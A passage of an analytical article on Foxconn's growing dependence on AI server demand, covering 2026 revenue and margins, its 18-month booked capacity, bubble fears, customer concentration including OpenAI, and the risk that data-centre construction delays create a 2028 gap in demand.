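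Even with enough money, neither Foxconn's factories nor the electricity grid could keep up with the pace Altman described. He may have meant it as a distant goal, in which case today's spending is the wrong comparison. But Foxconn has to decide on factories a year or two ahead, and the cloud companies' budgets are a much better guide for those decisions. Liu seems to agree. Speaking to shareholders about the cloud companies, he said, "Their capital expenditure is our market."

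### Foxconn's growing dependence on AI

Foxconn's revenue has grown strongly without any publicly known order from OpenAI. Revenue for January to November 2026 was NT$10.23 trillion (about $310 billion), above NT$10 trillion for the first time, and November's revenue was 49% higher than a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *AI仍強勁！ 鴻海累計1~11月營收破新台幣10兆大關* (2026).

Cloud and networking products are the main cause. Their share of revenue passed half for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, at 51%, and rose to 54%, or about $49 billion, in the third quarter. Liu expects AI infrastructure to reach 60% to 65% of revenue within three to five years, according to 凤凰网科技.

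Foxconn has so far gained from higher sales, but not yet from the higher gross margin that Liu hoped "one-stop" AI systems would bring. *鴻海Q3獲利創高、EPS達5.51元！營業利益率也改善 全年展望喊上修* (黃, 2026) reports that gross margin was 6.02% in the third quarter, 0.33 percentage points lower than a year before, mainly because the mix of products changed. A rack full of expensive chips can lower the gross margin while raising profit, because Foxconn adds little to the price of the chips it passes on. The operating margin, which also counts costs such as research and administration, rose by 0.4 percentage points to 3.83% because those costs grew more slowly than sales.

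Liu hopes that Foxconn's share of the AI server market will reach about 45% in 2027, on the way to its target of half. A larger share would strengthen Foxconn's position with suppliers, but it would not protect the company if the market shrank. If the market shrank by a fifth, a half share would give Foxconn only as much business as 40% gives it now.

Foxconn's claim that customers have booked all its capacity for at least 18 months fits the rest of the evidence. The company forecast that its AI rack shipments would more than double in 2026, according to Morningstar, and warned that demand may keep exceeding supply even as new capacity comes into use, according to The Straits Times. The SpaceX order alone would take 13 weeks of output at 1,000 racks a week. But "booked" can mean anything from a paid order to a forecast that a customer may revise, and Liu did not say how easily customers could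 cancel.

A full order book also strengthens Foxconn's position with OpenAI. As long as other customers will buy everything Foxconn can make, it doesn't need an order from OpenAI to justify a new production line, and it has less reason to commit engineers and floor space to a rack that only OpenAI wants.

Foxconn is also investing more of its own money. According to 凤凰网's *鸿海：未来18个月AI服务器产能已被订满* (2026), Liu said in October that the company's yearly AI investment might exceed the planned $3 billion to $5 billion, depending on how many of the parts it decides to make itself. In late 2025 the range was $2 billion to $3 billion.

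### Fears of a bubble

Many investors doubt that spending on AI data centres can continue at this rate, especially with borrowing costs rising. Foxconn's shares had gained only 4% in 2026 by 12 November, against 49% for Taiwan's main index, according to Dunya News' *Taiwan's Foxconn reports 34% rise in Q3 profit, beats forecasts* (2026). The index depends heavily on TSMC, so the gap does not reliably measure fear about AI. Even so, shares in a company with record profits and a full order book would normally have risen more.

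Liu rejects the idea of a bubble and expects double-digit growth in 2027. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn sees double-digit growth amid 2027 K-shaped AI market*, reports that Liu forecasts a K-shaped market, in which businesses tied to AI data centres rise while others fall.

He argues that important customers have barely started buying. In July 2026 he said that two of four groups of AI customers had yet to reach full-scale demand (Tu, 2026, *Two of four AI customer groups yet to reach full-scale demand*). In October he named governments and ordinary companies as the slow adopters, while model developers and cloud companies accounted for most demand. This could mean years of further growth, or it could equally mean that the largest buyers are building for users who may not come or may not pay enough.

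He also argued in November 2025 that Foxconn can ignore the contest between AI companies because all of them need hardware. The SpaceX order supports this. SpaceX rents out computing power and has signed agreements with OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and Google, according to 张, so Foxconn can earn money from OpenAI's rivals as well as from OpenAI.

Liu said in October that if one customer cut its spending, others might make up for it. He said a slowdown across the industry would be a greater challenge for Foxconn and its suppliers.

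For example, Foxconn might have five equally large AI customers, each with a 20% chance of halving its orders in a given year. If they decide independently, all five will cut in the same year only about once in 3,000 years. If they all depend on the same lenders and the same hopes for AI, they may all cut together, which would give Foxconn a 20% chance of losing half its AI business in any year. The expected loss is 10% of that business in both cases, but having several customers makes a large loss much less likely only when they decide independently.

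One reason to take the second case seriously is that several of Foxconn's customers build data centres partly for OpenAI's use. If OpenAI added six gigawatts a year through these companies and Foxconn made 40% of the racks, its share would be worth about $59 billion a year. That equals 30% of the sales of Foxconn's cloud and networking division at their current annual rate. The figure is probably much lower today, since OpenAI is not yet adding capacity that fast. Still, Foxconn could lose a lot of business if OpenAI ran short of money, even though OpenAI has not committed to buying anything from it.

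Construction delays could hurt Foxconn even if demand for AI stays strong. Morgan Stanley warned that late data centres in the United States could create a temporary "air pocket" in the AI supply chain in 2028, according to Morningstar. A cloud company can't use racks until its building has power, so it asks the manufacturer to deliver later. At 1,000 racks a week and $4 million each, a four-week pause would leave $16 billion of finished racks undelivered, nearly seven times Foxconn's net profit in the third quarter. Foxconn would have less money tied up in those racks where the customer has already paid for the chips.

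Politics could lengthen the delays. EconoTimes reports that after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Liu said he would follow US policy closely because of concern about possible limits on AI data centres.

A gap in demand in 2028 would coincide with the end of Foxconn's booked period, when a rack designed with OpenAI might also be ready for production. Foxconn would then have spare capacity and could offer OpenAI a better price, so OpenAI would have less need for an option to secure scarce racks.
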